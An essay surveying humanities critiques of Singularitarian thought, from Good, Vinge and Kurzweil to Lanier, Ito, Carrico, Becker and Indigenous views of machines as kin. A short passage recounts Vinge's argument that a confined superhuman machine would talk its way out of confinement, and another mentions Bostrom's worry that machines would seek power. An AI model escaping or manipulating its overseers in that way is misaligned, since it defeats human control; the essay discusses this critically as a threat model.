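# Humanities critiques of Singularitarian thinking: engineering reason, cultural diversity and imagined futures

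## What Singularitarians believe and what their critics charge

Singularitarianism is a movement of people who expect machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence, and who want to bring that event about or make it go well. They call the event the singularity, a hypothesised point after which change becomes too fast or strange for people to foresee. The movement took shape on mailing lists and in small institutes from about 1990, and its best-known writers are a mathematician who wrote science fiction, an inventor and a self-taught AI theorist. Scholars in the humanities and some technologists object that Singularitarians treat history, culture and human purposes as parts of an engineering problem, and so leave out other ideas of the future. These objections have little to do with whether the machines will arrive.

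### From Good's machine to Kurzweil's curve

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, set out the core argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He also claimed that human survival depends on building one early, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. In his view, it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

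Good's premises show that a second machine is possible, but not that a runaway series will follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, stated the missing condition in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If that average is *k*, the total number of improvements is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. When *k* is 0.9, the total approaches a limit of 10. When *k* is 1.1, it passes 1,200 within fifty rounds and keeps growing until something physical stops it. Good's definition doesn't specify whether the actual value of *k* is above or below 1.

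The name came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes him as saying that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, comparing the arrival of greater intelligences to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. He presented it partly as a problem for novelists, who could set an intelligible story more than a century ahead only if a nuclear war slowed progress in between. John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in history, but Vinge took him to mean technical progress in general, whereas Vinge himself had one cause in mind, the creation of something smarter than humans.

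Vinge gave the fuller argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He wrote that superhuman intelligence might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks and their users, from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought prevention was hopeless because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country that forbids it only lets someone else get it first. He did not expect confinement to work either. He compared it to locking a person in a house with captors who think a million times more slowly; sooner or later, the prisoner would talk their way out. He still thought people could have some influence over how the process starts, as with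 the small push that begins an avalanche, but conceded that it may not be clear which push is right.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the singularity as a period rather than a moment, ending in a merger of people with their technology. Kurzweil bases the forecast on his "law of accelerating returns". In his models, the pace of technological change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. If each decade is credited with the pace it reaches at its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800, which is the same order of magnitude. Both totals depend on the doubling and on the assumption that progress can be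 measured in years at all.

Curves like this are older than computers. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, Fisher and Severini (2025) point to one of the earliest examples, by the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier.

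These versions of the Singularity are less compatible than their shared name suggests. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay separates Kurzweil's accelerating change from Vinge's unforeseeable future and Good's self-improving machine. The modest forms support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Anyone who extends today's computing trends to predict the year 2099 assumes that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is predictable and that smarter minds would not break the trend. Some writers also use the word for superintelligent machines, usually as a danger, while others use it for enhanced humans, usually as a hope (Eden 2016, in *The Singularity Controversy*), so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

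### From believer to activist

Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. He belonged to the Extropians, a circle around the philosopher Max More whose members hoped to overcome human limits, including death. According to a page on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky later asked Potts for ownership of the word and got it.

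In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", so mere belief was not enough. A Singularitarian had to expect the same outcome for herself as for the rest of humanity, but that outcome could be extermination. The emphasis on making the singularity go well grew soon afterwards, as Yudkowsky came to doubt that high intelligence would bring benevolence. Kurzweil loosened the term again in 2005, applying it to anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for his or her own life.

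Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to carry out the activist version. From 2006 to 2012 the annual Singularity Summit brought researchers and the public together, and Yudkowsky's essays on the website LessWrong drew a community interested in rationality and AI risk. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher with roots in the same transhumanist circles, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Kurzweil and the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis helped found Singularity University in September 2008. NASA (2009) announced that it would lease space at its Ames research centre in California to the university for a nine-week graduate programme and short courses for executives.

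In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit, and the Singularity Institute, the research side of the movement, agreed to give up its name to avoid confusion. MIRI (2013) attributed its choice of the blander "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" to market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere that sounded too narrow or "partisan". Singularity University, the side of the movement that teaches executives, kept the word and still tells prospective students that the next hundred years will hold 20,000 years of technological change.

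By this point "Singularitarian" covers a forecast, a programme of action and a culture, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. The forecast is that machines will surpass us, perhaps soon, with enormous consequences. The programme is to hasten the event, make it safe, or train leaders for it. The culture is harder to define but easy to recognise. The Observer (1995) reported that Extropians had their own T-shirts, handshake, greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and adopted names. A glossary that More (2001) compiled for the group includes "deathism", for the acceptance of death, and "neophobe", for a person who fears change.

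One can accept any of these without the others. Vinge, for example, accepted the forecast but was uneasy about it, writing that he would be more comfortable regarding these events from a thousand years away. Showing that the culture is parochial therefore does not refute the forecast. Nor would the arrival of the machines on schedule show that the culture had asked the right questions about them.

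Many people who now build or study advanced AI share the Singularitarian forecast but avoid the name. Fisher and Severini call them "transformationalists" and argue that the Singularitarian movement fell out of fashion while its assumptions spread. Some backed away because Kurzweil's talk of cosmic destiny sounded religious. Others, including Bostrom, replaced "inevitable" with "likely". Fisher and Severini doubt that either group has really abandoned the older picture of history. The move to probabilities seems a bigger concession than they allow, though, because a probability can go down.

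By late 2026, the forecast is close to the mainstream of the AI industry, and leaders of the largest laboratories openly plan for systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governments have partly followed, and now treat superintelligence as a policy issue and negotiate with the companies over safety.

### The critics' four claims

The critics' charge consists of four claims that need different kinds of evidence, though critics often make them all at once, as a complaint about a type of person.

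One charge is that engineers dominate the movement and have given it their engineering rationality, the habit of stating a problem as a goal, a model and some constraints, then looking for the best solution. A satnav, for example, takes an address as its goal, a road map as its model and perhaps avoiding toll roads as a constraint. It finds the quickest route, but it can't help you decide whether to make the trip. Joichi Ito, in *Resisting Reduction* (2017), and Jaron Lanier, both technologists themselves, object to extending this habit to society at large. They could quote many passages from the early texts. Yudkowsky's *Principles* describe the singularity as "something really cool that happens when we press a button", and insist that greater-than-human intelligence requires better hardware, not a new personal philosophy. The tone is playful and Yudkowsky later filed the text as obsolete,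 but Singularity University's ten original fields of study show a similar emphasis. They range from nanotechnology to finance, with ethics combined with policy and law in a single field, and they don't include history, literature or religion. Whether engineers actually outnumber everyone else in the movement would have to be checked by counting, especially since its leading names include a novelist and a philosopher.

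Critics also charge that the movement's abstractions absorb objections, restating them in the theory's own terms so that the theory need not change. They blame this on reduction, which means explaining or modelling something with fewer quantities than it seems to have. For example, a school mark of 62 per cent in mathematics allows a child to be compared with her classmates, and hides the fact that she can do algebra but not fractions. Kurzweil's "years of progress" similarly put the steam engine and the vaccine on one scale. If somebody objects that no technology improves exponentially for ever, Kurzweil agrees, but replies that each technology levels off just as the next takes over, so the overall curve keeps climbing. He answers the objection that something human will be lost by saying that the critic has misunderstood how subtle the machines will become.

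Some of this answers criticism rather than absorbing it. The reply about successive technologies would fail if no successor appeared, and Vinge said in 1993 that a failed forecast might look like hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s. The reply about lost humanity is more troubling, because it treats a question about what people should value as a question about what machines will be able to do. *The Singularity Prophets*, in the magazine Current Affairs, makes a related complaint that Bostrom's careful "mays" and "probablys" can protect him from criticism while readers remember only the nightmare. That seems unfair as it stands, since leaving out the hedges would be worse.

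Critics also say that the movement leaves out other cultures and unusual thinkers. *Current Affairs* describes those who dominate the discussion as "mostly white, mostly male", without offering a count. Yudkowsky's *Principles* raises a more basic issue than demographics by arguing that technology of this power would relate to all humans in exactly the same way, and that ideological differences between them "wouldn't raise a blip". He meant this generously, as a reason why no faction could keep the singularity for itself, but a humanities reader may take it to mean that the differences between human traditions are too small to be worth studying. The Extropians were themselves unconventional, so the complaint about unusual thinkers must concern which kinds of unconventional thinking the movement welcomes. Fisher and Severini note that most accounts of the movement's origins overlook Pierre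 Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit whose ideas strongly resemble those of the movement.

The critics' last charge is that the movement narrows the futures other people can imagine. Here they borrow the term "sociotechnical imaginary" from the study of science and society, where it means a shared vision of a desirable future that technology is expected to bring. Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, in *Shaping the future*, trace the concept from a 2009 version about nations to Sheila Jasanoff's broader 2015 version, which covers visions that are "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed". Such a vision can also concern what a society does without. Research at the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society describes how Austrians came to picture their country as free of nuclear power and genetically modified food, and how they use that picture to judge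 new technologies.

The singularity partly fits the definition. Institutes, summits and a university have stabilised and performed it, and Kurzweil's version is plainly meant to be desirable. Vinge's is not, since its possible outcomes include human extinction. Critics worry that, with the two versions paired, the public hears of paradise or catastrophe and little in between, a split *Current Affairs* calls "rapture or ruin". In its strong form, the worry is about foreclosure, which means removing an alternative future from consideration without arguing against it. Vinge did not foreclose the option of leaving superhuman machines unbuilt, because he argued against it, saying that competitors would build them anyway. But people can repeat his conclusion without his argument, and Fisher and Severini point out that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first, the same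 pressure Vinge relied on when he said nobody could stop.

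## The case against treating the world as an engineering problem

One of the fullest early statements of this case came from inside the computer industry. Jaron Lanier, a musician and computer scientist who helped to create virtual reality, had spent twenty years among the people he was criticising. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called their beliefs "cybernetic totalism" and thought these were so widespread among his colleagues that they no longer bothered to state them. Cybernetics is the study of feedback and control, in thermostats as well as animals. Lanier admired its founder, Norbert Wiener, and considered cybernetics a great metaphor, but he objected to people who treated it as the only one.

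### One metaphor among many

Lanier listed six beliefs:

1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or is a side effect that doesn't matter.
4. Darwin's account of evolution, or something like it, is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. The exponential improvement of computer hardware will make information systems better as well as bigger and faster.
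6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and quite soon, perhaps around 2020, computers will change life so much that being human becomes impossible or unrecognisable.

Only the last of these is the singularity. Lanier thought it followed naturally from the rest, and wondered whether thinkers who accepted most of the list, such as the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, were comfortable with this conclusion. His doubts about the prophecy were mostly about the poor quality of software, and he asked readers to judge them separately from his objections to the worldview.

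Lanier called the worldview's academic ambitions "campus imperialism", meaning a discipline's claim that its viewpoint contains those of all its rivals. Physicists made this claim for much of the twentieth century, and "postmodern" humanities scholars did so later. Lanier expected technologists to win this contest because they change everybody else's daily life, but he didn't think winning would make them right. For example, a phone maker can change courtship without its engineers understanding it.

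The imperial viewpoint also lets its holders skip a lot of work. Lanier remembered the thrill of early computer graphics in the 1970s, when programmers felt they had created all possible images at once, since any image was just another arrangement of bits. A grid of 100 by 100 squares, each black or white, can show 2^10,000 different pictures, a number with 3,011 digits. These include a crude likeness of everyone who has ever lived. A programmer who understands the grid has, in a sense, all of these pictures without having learned anything about any one of them.

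Lanier saw the same thing happen to culture when his colleagues described it as a population of "memes", ideas that compete for room in human brains. Someone who classes a lullaby and an advertising jingle as memes can compare how fast they spread without asking what either one means or who sings it to whom. Once this general description seems complete, any particular song seems like just another combination of the same elements.

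In Lanier's view, the mistake is to confuse a workable perspective with a superior one. He sometimes found it beautiful to think of a person as a gene's way of making more genes, or as a sexual organ that machines use to reproduce. But he also quoted the anthropologist Steve Barnett, who observed that a person could just as reasonably be called excrement's way of making more excrement. Since a person can be reduced in so many ways, the fact that one reduction is possible doesn't show that it is the best.

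This argument works well against a claim of supremacy, but it doesn't show that anyone who studies memes must neglect the lullaby. Lanier himself credited the extension of Darwin's ideas into psychology and the humanities with some "luminous insights". The neglect he describes is a habit, and his evidence for it is mostly his long acquaintance with the people concerned. That evidence has some value, given who those people were, but it is less systematic than a survey.

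### Intelligence without a mind

Reducing the world to information seems most likely to leave out subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or be afraid. Lanier described arguing about this with Dennett, who would reply that experience is an illusion, produced when one part of a machine models the rest. Lanier answered that an illusion is itself an experience, so experience is the one thing that nobody can explain away as an illusion. Edge, the website that published the manifesto, ran responses from about a dozen people, including Dennett and the physicists Freeman Dyson and Philip Anderson.

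Ray Kurzweil, surprisingly, sides with Lanier on this point. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he writes that scientists can match brain activity to people's reports of what they feel, but that no device could detect the feeling itself unless its designers had built philosophical assumptions into it. A scientist can therefore describe the world consistently without mentioning consciousness. Some people conclude from this that consciousness isn't real, but Kurzweil thinks philosophy has a critical role because measurement can't settle the matter, and he says that a world with nobody to experience it may as well not exist. He does not accept the label "cybernetic totalist".

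Kurzweil, the best-known prophet of the singularity, therefore rejects one of the beliefs on Lanier's list, which makes the list look less like a single creed. But his concession that no instrument can detect experience is also awkward for him, because he expects people to merge with their technology. If he is right, engineers couldn't test the most important thing about the project, which is whether a person had survived the move into a machine or left behind a very good imitation.

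Kurzweil also accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to underrate where their field is going. His example was a group of biochemists in 1985 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and who scoffed at a plan to finish it in fifteen years. At a constant pace the job would take 10,000 years, but if the pace doubles every year, it ends in the fourteenth year. The example is good and relevant to the forecast, but it doesn't address whether culture is best understood as information.

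David Golumbia, who wrote *The Cultural Logic of Computation*, argues that Singularitarians confuse intelligence with mind. In remarks published in *The other digital dualism*, a post on the writer Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, he agrees that machines are more intelligent than people if intelligence means doing mathematics, retrieving facts or following complex logic. But he says they lack a mind, or at least one much like a human's, and that nobody knows how to describe a mind apart from a body. He accuses Singularitarians of bringing back Descartes's division between mind and body while professing to be strict materialists. Carr also cites a 1992 interview in which the computer scientist Danny Hillis divided humans into a "metabolic thing", the monkey that walks around, and an "intelligent thing", made up of ideas and culture, and placed all the value in the second.

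One of Carr's readers called his target a straw man, and another, Seth Finkelstein, was reminded of the clergy who thought Darwin had insulted humanity by relating it to apes. The charge of dualism does seem too quick. Someone who points out that a song can exist on vinyl or on tape isn't claiming that songs are made of spirit. Hillis's remark is more open to the charge, since he claims that the body doesn't matter, which goes beyond saying that minds could run on other hardware.

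Golumbia's distinction seriously threatens the Singularitarian hope of living on as software. But it does little to weaken I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, since a machine with no mind could still design its successor.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on human and artificial intelligence, draws a religious version of the distinction, starting from the belief that intelligence is part of how God made humans in his own image. According to a news agency report, LaPresse's *Holy See* (2025), the note calls AI's computational abilities "only a fraction of the broader possibilities of the human mind" and denies that AI can replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. Readers who don't share the theology will want another reason to accept the denial. Lanier also acknowledged that his decision to keep computers outside his "circle of empathy", the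 set of beings a person treats as near equals, rested ultimately on his faith.

### Steering a system from the inside

In *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, the blog version of his manifesto *Resisting Reduction*, Ito attributes Singularitarians' confidence to their success. He says they have repeatedly watched computers do what everyone said computers couldn't, and have come to believe that the world is "knowable", that a computer can simulate it, and that enough processing power will overcome its messiness as it overcame every earlier problem. Their success, he adds, has also made them rich and surrounded them with people who agree with them. Ito, then at the MIT Media Lab, compares the result to a machine with positive feedback and nothing to damp it.

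Explaining why people believe something doesn't refute it, and a long run of successes is evidence for the belief. Ito's case therefore depends on the remaining problems being different in kind, and he argues that they are. Climate change, poverty, chronic disease and terrorism arise in what he calls complex adaptive systems, whose parts keep adjusting to one another. In his view, more resources and tighter control will not solve these problems, because earlier solutions that relied on control helped to create many of them.

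Satnavs illustrate Ito's point. If only one driver has a satnav, its designer can treat traffic as a given and route around it, but when every driver has one, the recommended side street fills up and is no longer the quickest route. The advice has changed the traffic it was based on. Ito quotes the designer Kevin Slavin: "You're Not Stuck In Traffic—You Are Traffic." Early cybernetics placed the scientist who observes a system and the engineer who adjusts it outside that system. Ito prefers second-order cybernetics, which places both inside it.

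People also adjust to models, and a crude model can look successful because it has made people cruder. Lanier noticed that Americans took out loans they didn't need because credit-rating programs rewarded a record of borrowing. The programs' picture of a reliable borrower became more accurate because borrowers had made themselves fit it. Lanier connected this with Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't, the machine may have become cleverer, but the human may also have become more stupid. Lanier's point about people adjusting to models is probably the best practical argument in the critique, since it doesn't depend on any mystery about consciousness.

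Ito's argument about curves is weaker. He points out that an S-curve, which eventually levels off, looks much like an exponential curve at the start. On the standard S-curve the growth rate is *r*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *x* is the present level, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the initial rate. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the rate is still 99 per cent of *r*, a difference too small for ordinary measurements to detect. At half the ceiling, the rate has fallen by half. So early data can't establish that growth will continue for ever, but they can't locate the ceiling either, and a curve that levels off far above human ability would still give Singularitarians most of what they expect. Besides, Kurzweil already accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves.

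Ito also says that Singularitarians await the day when "all curves go vertical". An exponential curve never does, because its height is finite on every date. That would require faster growth, such as a quantity proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), which becomes infinite when the time *t* reaches *T*. His claim that they all think the world "tamable" also fits some of them badly. Vernor Vinge, for example, doubted that anyone could confine a superhuman machine or predict what would follow it.

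Ito's historical examples are B. F. Skinner's behaviourism and eugenics. Behaviourism left schools with drill and practice long after researchers found that this method suits only a narrow range of learning. Eugenics oversimplified the role of genes in society and helped fuel the Nazi genocide. Both examples are good reasons to fear simple theories about people, but they are weaker evidence against science itself, because scientists did much of the correcting, with better theories of learning and heredity.

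Ito proposes instead that designers think of themselves as participants and prefer "Humility over Control". He follows the systems scientist Donella Meadows, who thought that changing a system's goals does far more than adjusting its settings. His model is an ecosystem, in which cells trade many molecular "currencies" with no master currency to convert them all, whereas human societies run mainly on money and power. He wants societies to use many measures of success, so he still wants to measure things, and he even writes of a "flourishing function". In effect, he is asking for many partial models instead of one, which is easier to defend than his claim that the world is unknowable.

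### Progress towards what?

Engineering starts from a goal, and the critics think Singularitarians get theirs without having to argue for it. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), Dale Carrico, a theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses three distinctions to explain how this happens. He is often scathing about the people he describes, but his distinctions don't depend on the insults.

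Carrico begins by arguing that there is no single thing called "technology", only particular tools and techniques that people invent, sell, repair, misuse and throw away. Some improve quickly for a while, others stall, and a few vanish. So a sentence like "technology is accelerating" has no proper subject, and it leaves out the people who decide which tools to build. This goes a bit far. Individual prices also move separately, but economists can still say that prices are rising if they publish the basket of goods they used. Carrico's point does mean that anyone who speaks of 20,000 years of progress in one century should say what they are counting.

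He next separates progress from destiny. All progress is progress towards some end, and people disagree about ends. His example is "enhancement", a word that sounds as if nobody could object to it. One way of teaching may raise exam results but weaken a critical, sociable temper. Suppose that School A scores 9 for exams and 3 for temper, while School B scores 5 and 8. If exams carry a weight of *w* and temper carries the rest, School A comes out ahead only when *w* is greater than 5/9. A parent cannot work out from the four scores what *w* should be. An engineer can find the better school once somebody supplies *w*, but the disagreement is about what *w* should be.

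Carrico argues that people avoid this quarrel by presenting their own ends as neutral or by declaring the outcome inevitable. He borrows from C. S. Lewis, who warned in the 1940s that what we call Man's power over Nature is a power that some men hold and may or may not share. Talk of destiny obscures who holds that power. Lanier had made a similar complaint, writing that there is "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility".

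Carrico's last distinction is between futurity and "The Future". Futurity is the openness of the present, which exists because many different people are contending over what happens next and nobody can know what they will do together. The idea comes from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who saw every action as a little like a birth, the start of something unpredictable. "The Future" is a destination that somebody describes now, out of present wishes and fears, and then presents as the place where everyone is going. Carrico thinks this forecloses other futures. He criticises "bioconservatives" just as severely, for wanting to preserve an ideal human who never existed, so he is not defending nature against machines.

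In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) gives an example of a goal hidden in a definition. In Grba's reading, Nick Bostrom's idea of existential risk counts a failure to reach technological maturity, or to spread beyond Earth, as an existential failure whatever its cause. This puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a fair and sustainable society that simply stopped developing its technology, which many people would call a success. Grba makes a related point about expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Writers on existential risk use it to compare courses of action, but someone must first decide what counts as valuable.

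Grba is less reliable on Bostrom's argument about dangerous machines. He objects that software has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom's worry is that power would help a machine achieve almost any purpose, and Grba's objection doesn't address this.

### Problems that more intelligence may not solve

When Lanier wrote, this was an argument among intellectuals. The science journalist John Horgan still treated it as a bit of a joke when he spoke as the token sceptic at the 2008 Singularity Summit. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) says he stopped treating it as a joke because of ChatGPT, and because some of the world's richest men had adopted versions of the idea and grown close to the American government.

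He recommends Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025). Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, described the book's argument to Hendrix (2025) in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*. Becker sees a "will to quantify" in the technology industry, a feeling that whatever can't be quantified doesn't matter and may not be real. He recognises it partly because physicists have it too. He thinks it leads people to see the universe as a store of resources that someone ought to be using efficiently, and so to demand endless growth.

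Becker answers that demand with arithmetic. If energy use grows by 3 per cent a year, it doubles about every 23 years. By his estimate, people would be using all the energy on Earth within a couple of centuries, the whole output of the sun a thousand years later, and that of the observable universe a few thousand years after that, so growth has to end somewhere. The calculation is persuasive, and it shows that quantifying things is sometimes the best way to refute a fantasy.

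Becker's main example of misplaced engineering is climate change. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that a superintelligence could make it fairly easy to deal with. Becker answers that the main difficulty is persuading people, including powerful people who profit from the present arrangement, and that more intelligence won't do that. He says a superintelligence could solve the problem only by taking over the world, "and we don't want that". He counts inequality and the danger of nuclear war as social problems of the same kind.

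This contrast is too sharp. Becker admits that more clean energy would help and that some of the technology for removing carbon from the air is missing. Cheaper clean power also changes who loses money by giving up coal, and therefore which political agreements are possible. Becker is more convincing when he denies that an invention can replace an agreement. Grba finds the same confusion in the industry's use of the verb "solve", quoting one person who hopes that an AI able to help with mathematics will let us "solve the economy of the world". Everyone can check the solution to an equation, but an economy's winners and losers disagree about whether it needs solving.

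Pope Francis called this outlook the "technocratic paradigm", and the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* warns that AI could promote it, encouraging people to see every problem in the world as one that technology alone can solve. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his successor Leo XIV (2026) gave the subject more weight by devoting an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to safeguarding the human person in the age of AI.

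In *The penalty of Adams*, a furious reply to Becker, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) accuses him of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence an impossible fantasy while wanting governments to regulate the companies that pursue it. But the two positions are consistent. A government may ban the sale of a miracle cure that doesn't work because patients spend money on it and give up other treatment.

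Ćirković also objects that social and technological solutions are not different kinds of thing, citing the novelist Ursula Le Guin's definition of technology as "the active human interface with the material world". In that broad sense, human societies have never solved anything without technology. This rules out a purely social remedy for global warming, but it does little to support Altman's suggestion. If technology includes the ways people organise themselves, then anyone who wants to fix the climate with technology has to work on those too, which is what Becker was asking for.

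The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) gives a calmer account of Becker's book in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. He says Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation", in which people need only align the AI and avoid the apocalypse, and technology will take care of everything else. But he agrees with Becker that these visions are not inherently stupid, and adds that the first breakthroughs might never have happened without them. He compares them to the fear of damnation that, in Max Weber's theory, drove Calvinists to work and save, and so helped start modern capitalism.

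### Whether anything resists reduction

The obvious reply from engineers is that modelling a thing doesn't deny its richness. A cardiologist can treat the heart as a pump without claiming that grief is a mechanical problem. Passengers using a map of the underground know that the streets it leaves out still exist. Every model omits something, and a complete one would be as hard to use as the world itself.

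The more careful critics accept this. Carrico says he does not want to belittle instrumental reasoning, only to keep it within its "proper precinct". Lanier objected to a perspective that claims to have triumphed over the others. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far to rely on a model, and one can settle that case by case by asking what the model left out and whether it mattered for the decision.

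The critics sometimes claim that there are things no model could capture, and some argue this better than others. Ito mostly asserts it. He asks readers to embrace "the unknowability—the irreducibility—of the real world", as though the two words meant the same, but something can be unpredictable and still be simulated. Weather follows physical laws that forecasters understand well and simulate every day, yet nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next spring. Philip Anderson, one of the physicists who later responded to Lanier on Edge, made a more exact case in his 1972 essay *More Is Different*. He accepted that everything obeys simple fundamental laws, but denied that one could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe, because new kinds of behaviour appear at each level of complexity and need concepts of their own. That is a good reason to think we still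 need biologists and historians, but it doesn't show that computers couldn't help them.

Lanier argues that whether a lump of matter is computing depends on a culture that reads its states as symbols. He doubts that Martians could tell a Macintosh from a space heater, since both use electricity and give off warmth. If he is right, information can't be the foundation of culture, because there would be no information without a culture to recognise it. But patient Martians might notice that pressing the same keys always produced the same patterns, and work out a good deal from that. Philosophers still disagree about this, and Lanier conceded that such disputes depend partly on "taste and faith".

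The argument about ends is stronger than either of these. Carrico takes from Lewis the old point that no amount of factual knowledge can establish what ought to be, and from Arendt the point that scientists have no special standing to judge what an achievement is worth. Arendt was writing about whether the conquest of space had increased the stature of man, a question she thought people had to answer in common sense and everyday language, with scientists taking part as fellow citizens. This argument doesn't depend on a shortage of computing power, so adding more doesn't weaken it.

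The case is also narrower than some critics suppose. Models can help people study one another's goals, discover that two of them conflict, and change their minds when they learn what a choice would require them to give up. When a government proposes to flood a valley for a reservoir, engineers can work out how much water it would hold and which houses would be flooded, and economists can estimate what payment the villagers would accept. Neither calculation settles whether the village should be for sale at all, which the villagers may still want to discuss.

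## The case that other cultures' futures are left out

The villagers and the engineers may also disagree about what a river is. Māori who live along the Whanganui River in New Zealand regard it as an ancestor, and in 2017 the country's parliament recognised it as a legal person. An engineer could treat this as one more constraint on the design of a dam, but someone who believes the river is an ancestor will ask why anyone proposed to dam it. Several critics think the singularity, like the engineer's view of the river, belongs to one culture. They see it as that culture's account of minds, tools and time, which its believers treat as universal.

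They reach this conclusion through different arguments about kinship, the nature of technology, the politics of forecasting, and the movement's origins, so a good reply to one can leave the others unanswered.

### Machines as relatives

*Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) replies to Joichi Ito's manifesto against reduction. It agrees with much of the manifesto, including the claim that everything is connected, but points out that Ito still makes human flourishing the goal. It proposes a wider "circle of relationships" that includes animals, plants, rocks and, in time, AI. Different authors wrote the sections on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, and all four authors say that they don't speak for their communities. They think these traditions accommodate non-human beings better than Western ones do. This claim is bolder, and easier to get wrong, than a call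 to "diversify" the conversation, which they say is not their aim.

The historian Noelani Arista begins the Hawaiian part with the story of Hāloa. The sky father and his daughter had a stillborn son, and kalo, or taro, the staple food of the islands, grew from his buried body. A second son took the same name. Hawaiians therefore regard the taro plant as an elder brother who feeds them and whom they must look after. People still avoid arguing when poi, a dish of pounded taro, is on the table.

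Arista connects the story with *pono*, a word for correctness and balance. Pono is judged by the health of the land and the people together, over generations, and Arista says that in Hawaiian thought it is hard to reduce to "a measure of one". She puns on *ʻāina*, the word for land, by writing AI as "ʻĀIna", something that feeds people and has a claim on them. Developers now imagine AI as a tool or slave that adds to their *mana*, their power and prestige, and she thinks this also damages relations among humans. She adds that multiplicities are "more aesthetically pleasurable than singularities".

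She had already tried to teach strangers one Hawaiian concept, *aloha*, which tourists know as "hello" and "goodbye". In 2015 she began posting a word a day to a Facebook group to explain it. Definitions didn't convey enough, so she added recordings of songs, chants and hula, and asked people to correct her mistakes. People who try to write down a human value for a computer to follow face a similar difficulty.

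The artist Archer Pechawis writes as a Plains Cree. The Cree language divides everything into animate and inanimate. A record player is animate but a record, a radio and a television are not, and certain toys become animate while a child is playing with them. Neither class is better, and both belong to the circle of kinship, *wahkohtowin*. When Pechawis suggested to a dinner party of mostly Native friends that AIs might belong to it too, most opposed the idea, some vehemently. He then asked Keith Goulet, an authority on the language, who began with what to call an AI. A younger one would be *nisîmis*, "my younger brother or sister". Goulet would accept such a relative with a proviso, which he explained by saying he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

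Pechawis fears "anonymous hyper-intelligences" that work for governments and corporations and carry out strategies based on the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples. He worries that these machines will do what their makers want, whereas Yudkowsky and others in his tradition fear that a powerful machine won't.

Suzanne Kite, also an artist, draws on Lakota practice for the idea that people make kinship and that making it requires sacrifice. In the *huŋká* ceremony two people become relatives, and according to an older account, the person who seeks the bond should give away all his possessions for the occasion. In Lakota thought, many non-human things also have spirits. Kite quotes her grandfather, who said that the stones in his hand were ancestors about to speak through him. Humans can draw such spirits out, or even bribe them, but cannot create them. On this view, science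 fiction scenes in which an engineer brings a machine to life misrepresent where life comes from. And because a computer's metals are mined, anyone who forms a relationship with an AI also forms one with the mine.

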